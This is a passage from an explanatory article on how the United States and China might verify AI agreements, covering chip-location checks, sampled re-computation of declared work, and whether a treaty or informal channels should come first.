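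Response times can also show roughly where a chip is. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded request and receives the reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by late 2025. It can confirm a chip's location if the owner cooperates, but it cannot find a chip that the owner has disconnected.

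Learning what the chips are doing is the hardest part, because the same cluster can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described six largely independent approaches to verification in a 2025 study. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

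One possible check starts with a recorder on the cables between the chips. The data centre's owner declares what work the chips have done. Inspectors pick parts of the recorded work at random and repeat them on a small computer that both sides trust, to see whether the results match the declaration. If a share f of the work is forbidden and they repeat n parts, they catch the cheat with probability

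1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the work is forbidden, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But the checks cover only chips the inspectors know about. Small differences between machines can make honest results look false, and each side must trust the recorder not to leak its own secrets or hide the other side's. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale development, but that many of the necessary devices had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

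In another 2025 study, Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford were somewhat more hopeful and thought existing techniques would be enough for some agreements. Both studies are more useful for judging a limit on very large clusters than a limit on better algorithms, which a few researchers can develop with little equipment. METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026 suggests that people with access to staff and records can measure progress in algorithms, but neither government has offered a rival's inspectors similar access. Even if the engineering succeeds, states would need time to install the devices in thousands of buildings.

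### Treaty first, or later?

People who think rivals need a treaty can point to what verification would involve. A government will not let foreign inspectors into data centres that also hold military and commercial secrets on the basis of an informal understanding between two presidents. It will want a text specifying which buildings inspectors may enter, what they may copy and who settles disputes. New START, the last American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and defined in detail what inspectors could count. Ratification also gives legislators a stake in the agreement, so a new president cannot abandon it as easily as the United States abandoned the REAIM process. On this view, vague statements can do harm because they let governments claim progress while their developers race.

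The opposite view is that governments should start with informal steps because treaties take too long. An American treaty normally needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after three decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. Officials can set up a telephone line or compare test methods now, and a later treaty would need both. Washington and Moscow agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

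The agreements so far support the claim about speed. The two governments announced a channel within weeks of their first talks in 2026, and the Lima statement achieved in one meeting what the Seoul text had not. There is less evidence that informal steps lead to stricter ones. The Geneva talks led to no further steps for two years, the REAIM process lost the support of both great powers, and the thresholds promised in Seoul never appeared. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he thought talks could still build confidence.

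Informal channels can also fail when governments most need them. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The contacts later recovered. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two militaries held talks in November 2026 on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

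A treaty would not remove this danger. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The nuclear testing halts show that a treaty is not always necessary, but a state can detect most nuclear explosions from outside the other's territory. With AI, it can detect only the largest clusters that way. Washington and Beijing could therefore try an informal limit on the size of new clusters fairly soon, each watching the other's building sites. A limit on what happens inside the buildings would need inspectors and detailed rules for them. The two governments could put those rules in a non-binding text, but they would still have to negotiate nearly everything a treaty contains.
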